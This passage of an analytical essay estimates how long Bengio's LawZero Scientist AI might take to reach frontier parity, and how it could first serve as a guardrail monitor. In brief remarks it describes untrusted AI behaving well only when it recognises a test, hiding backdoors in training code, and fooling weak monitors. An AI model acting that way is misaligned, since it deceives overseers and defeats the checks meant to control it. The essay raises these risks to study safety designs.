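| 5 | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |
| 16 | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 64 | 4.5 years | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

The 2.5-fold column shows what would happen if growth slowed to about the rate at which the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing, 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI points out that they may use a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total production. Slower growth would make the lag longer in years, but the Predictor would be no worse, because the leading developers would also have taken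 longer to make the same progress.

Nobody has measured a compute penalty for Scientist AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expected similar training costs, which would mean a penalty close to 1 and almost no lag. One reason to doubt this is that the Explainer adds work to training. If training with it took five times as much arithmetic as ordinary training on the same text, and the network learned no more, the penalty would be 5 and the lag one year. If the network learned much more from the explanations than from plain text, the penalty could be below 1, which would put Scientist AI ahead.

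With equal budgets and a constant penalty of 5, Scientist AI would stay a year behind the frontier for as long as computation kept growing at this rate. To catch up, LawZero or its partners would have to remove the penalty or spend five times as much as the leading developers. Some customers might accept a system that is a year behind if it is more reliable. Bengio expects the first users of early versions to be in high-risk fields, where demand for reliability is greatest.

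### What LawZero can pay for

LawZero had much less money than the leading companies from the start. It began in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised a little over US$35 million by early 2026, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that, besides the Gates Foundation, LawZero's backers included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, two funders concerned with catastrophic risks.

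Governments then became the main source of money. In February 2026 Canada signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The Canadian and German commitment followed in September. It will pay for an office in Berlin and for dedicated computing in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

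LawZero announced funding of up to CAD 300 million, a little over US$200 million. Before that commitment, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions would still be "peanuts" next to what the leading companies have, but enough for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions from companies, governments or philanthropists.

A rough calculation suggests that a LawZero model could lag the frontier by about four years. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier rise 3.5-fold a year, so a frontier model would cost about $4.3 billion to train in 2026. If LawZero spent $100 million, about half of its new funding, on one training run, it would have about 1/43 of that budget. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference amounts to a lag of 2.3 years. A compute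 penalty of 16 would add 1.7 years.

LawZero would fall further behind if its budget stayed the same. Each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance every year, while the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold. Each year on a fixed budget would therefore add about nine months to the lag.

A large backer could close the funding gap quickly. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $4.3 billion is less than half a percent of one year's total. A company that already owned enough chips could start training almost at once. Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced systems, so that no single company or country controls them. If such a coalition wanted its own gigawatt-scale data centre, construction alone would take about two years, by Epoch AI's estimate.

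### AI that speeds up AI research

All these durations come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and AI now does part of it. The best evidence on how much this speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

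*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

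AI has also become good at deciding which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks and had a separate coding agent carry out the experiments it chose. Claude used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This should be especially valuable to LawZero, which has far fewer chips than its rivals.

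The effect on the race depends on which approach speeds up. Suppose Scientist AI starts four years behind language models and makes as much progress each year as they used to make in three, while language models continue at their old pace.

| Who speeds up | Scientist AI's progress per year | Language models' progress per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 1 | 2 years |
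| Both, twofold | 6 | 2 | 1 year |
| Only language models, twofold | 3 | 2 | 4 years |
| Only language models, threefold | 3 | 3 | Never |

Doubling the speed of all AI research would halve the wait for Scientist AI, but it would also bring forward the dangerous systems that Scientist AI is meant to make unnecessary, so LawZero would have less time to finish.

LawZero will probably gain less from AI assistance than the leading companies, which can use their strongest models before releasing them. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and how far it applies to messier work is uncertain. LawZero's software for labelling data is ordinary programming, which AI does well. Its training objective is harder to work on, because nobody can calculate the posterior that the Predictor should match, so an AI has no simple way to check whether a change has helped.

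Bengio also asks companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, although this is the fastest way to use AI in research. Such a system may behave well only when it recognises a test, and it could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to read in full. A backdoor in the Predictor's training code would undermine LawZero's own safety argument, so LawZero cannot hand the whole design to existing models without giving up much of what makes Scientist AI attractive. It can still use them for work that people can check.

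### Whether a new paradigm could rise suddenly

Some researchers think the historical durations are misleading because the next paradigm could take over almost without warning. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, wrote that he expected a more brain-like learning method to look unimportant for a long time. Once it does something impressive that language models cannot, he guessed, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost everything. Thirty researchers could do that much work in a year.

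Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. An AI would achieve little until it had the whole core, and then it could learn almost anything. He compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker version of any new paradigm would come first. People would combine it with language models, which would make progress more gradual. The first successes would also need enormous computation, and making the method efficient would take time. He estimated that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to far surpass the best humans as it did to reach skilled human play. He added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model,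 yet building one as good as today's took many years of research.

Greenblatt gave about a 10 percent chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will come before AI can fully automate AI research. He put two years of progress at perhaps a 400-fold gain in computation, counting better methods as extra computation. At that rate, Scientist AI could overcome a 16-fold compute penalty with a jump worth a little under one year. He gave only a 3 percent chance to Byrnes's more extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group gets there.

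Byrnes answered that mixing in imitation would hold a brain-like method back, since a person who hears an odd claim asks what it means instead of simply repeating it. He may be right about brains, but Greenblatt's picture fits Scientist AI better. Scientist AI keeps the transformer and learns mostly from the same text as language models, and LawZero plans to add early versions to existing systems. The histories also support Greenblatt. AlexNet's win changed computer vision within a year, but a smaller network of the same kind was reading postcodes 23 years earlier.

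Byrnes also argued online with a sceptic who thought a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to go from conception to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly what people can, within seven years. Byrnes pointed to GPT-1, which used an approach that almost nobody took seriously in 2018. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on that approach, and GPT-1's successors could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought an even chance of success within seven years was a reasonable starting point.

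The sceptic replied that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. Even people who expected them to get there soon allowed another two to seven years, or nine to 14 in total. The sceptic also noted that the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who has his own plan for a different kind of AI, had said in 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

GPT-1 is a favourable example because Byrnes could choose it after seeing what happened. It also used the transformer, which was already the best method for translation. Still, 42 percent of the eight paradigms had reached parity after seven years, or 29 percent with the three marginal ones included. If the goal is parity with the best existing systems, Byrnes's even chance is too high, but it is closer to these rates than "extremely unlikely" is. AGI is a harder goal, and these histories provide little evidence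 about it.

Byrnes argued that a new method could use computing power, software and expertise that did not exist in 2018. Another participant replied that much of this was designed for current methods. That objection matters little for Scientist AI, which uses the same networks and most of the same tools as those methods.

### The lower bar for a guardrail

Scientist AI can be useful as a guardrail long before it matches frontier models. It only has to catch harmful actions that existing monitors miss, without blocking too many harmless ones. A small monitor may be too easy for a clever agent to fool. Bengio argues that a full language model needs about as much computation as the agent it monitors and may itself be dishonest.

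A weaker monitor can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a company's monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and the Predictor misses 30 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 3 percent. If the Predictor also misses everything the company's monitor misses, adding it catches no more harmful actions. The Predictor's different objective and data should make its mistakes less like those of the company's monitor, although a version fine-tuned from an ordinary language model might still miss some of the same things as that model.

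False alarms could be a bigger obstacle to adoption. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions, and an agent takes 100 actions to finish a task, the guardrail will interrupt about 63 percent of tasks. To interrupt fewer than one task in ten, it could wrongly block at most one harmless action in a thousand.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could build a small guardrail, or fine-tune an existing model into one, fairly quickly if it had enough staff. Reinforcement learning, the closest precedent for fine-tuning, led to InstructGPT two years after GPT-3 and to o1 four years after GPT-3. If a guardrail is demonstrated in 2027, the same intervals would put it in regular use between 2029 and 2031. It could happen sooner, because a company can add a guardrail without retraining its main model.

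A full replacement would take longer. Bengio expects the version that can act as an agent to take "more years than months", and it would need about as much computation as the best current models. In January 2026 he told Goldman that a technical solution was possible "in a reasonable number of years". If that means five years from the first demonstration, Kahneman and Tversky's correction moves the estimate toward the eight histories' median of 11 years. With a correlation of 0.2 between early guesses and outcomes, the corrected estimate is 11 − 0.2 × (11 − 5) = 9.8 years, or late 2036. The survival estimate also reaches even odds between 2033 and 2038 if the three marginal paradigms are left out, but not until 2050 if they are included.

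### Before or after AGI

Forecasts of AGI made in late 2026 vary widely. A simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, possibly less than a year away (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). At the longer end, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

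If AGI arrives by 2028, LawZero will have had at most about a year after its first demonstration. A Predictor trained from scratch could reach parity in that time only if it did so as quickly as the transformer did, even though the change is harder to make and LawZero has much less money than its competitors. An early guardrail is possible on that schedule. If full automation takes until 2040, LawZero and its partners will have 13 years, and 41 to 56 percent of past paradigms reached parity within that time.

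Very capable AI could also finish building Scientist AI much faster than these histories suggest. But it would be doing that work before anyone had a trusted system to check it, which is the situation Bengio wants to avoid. If the shortest forecasts are right, his plan therefore depends on a guardrail making existing systems safer for long enough to build the rest, or on companies and governments agreeing to slow down.
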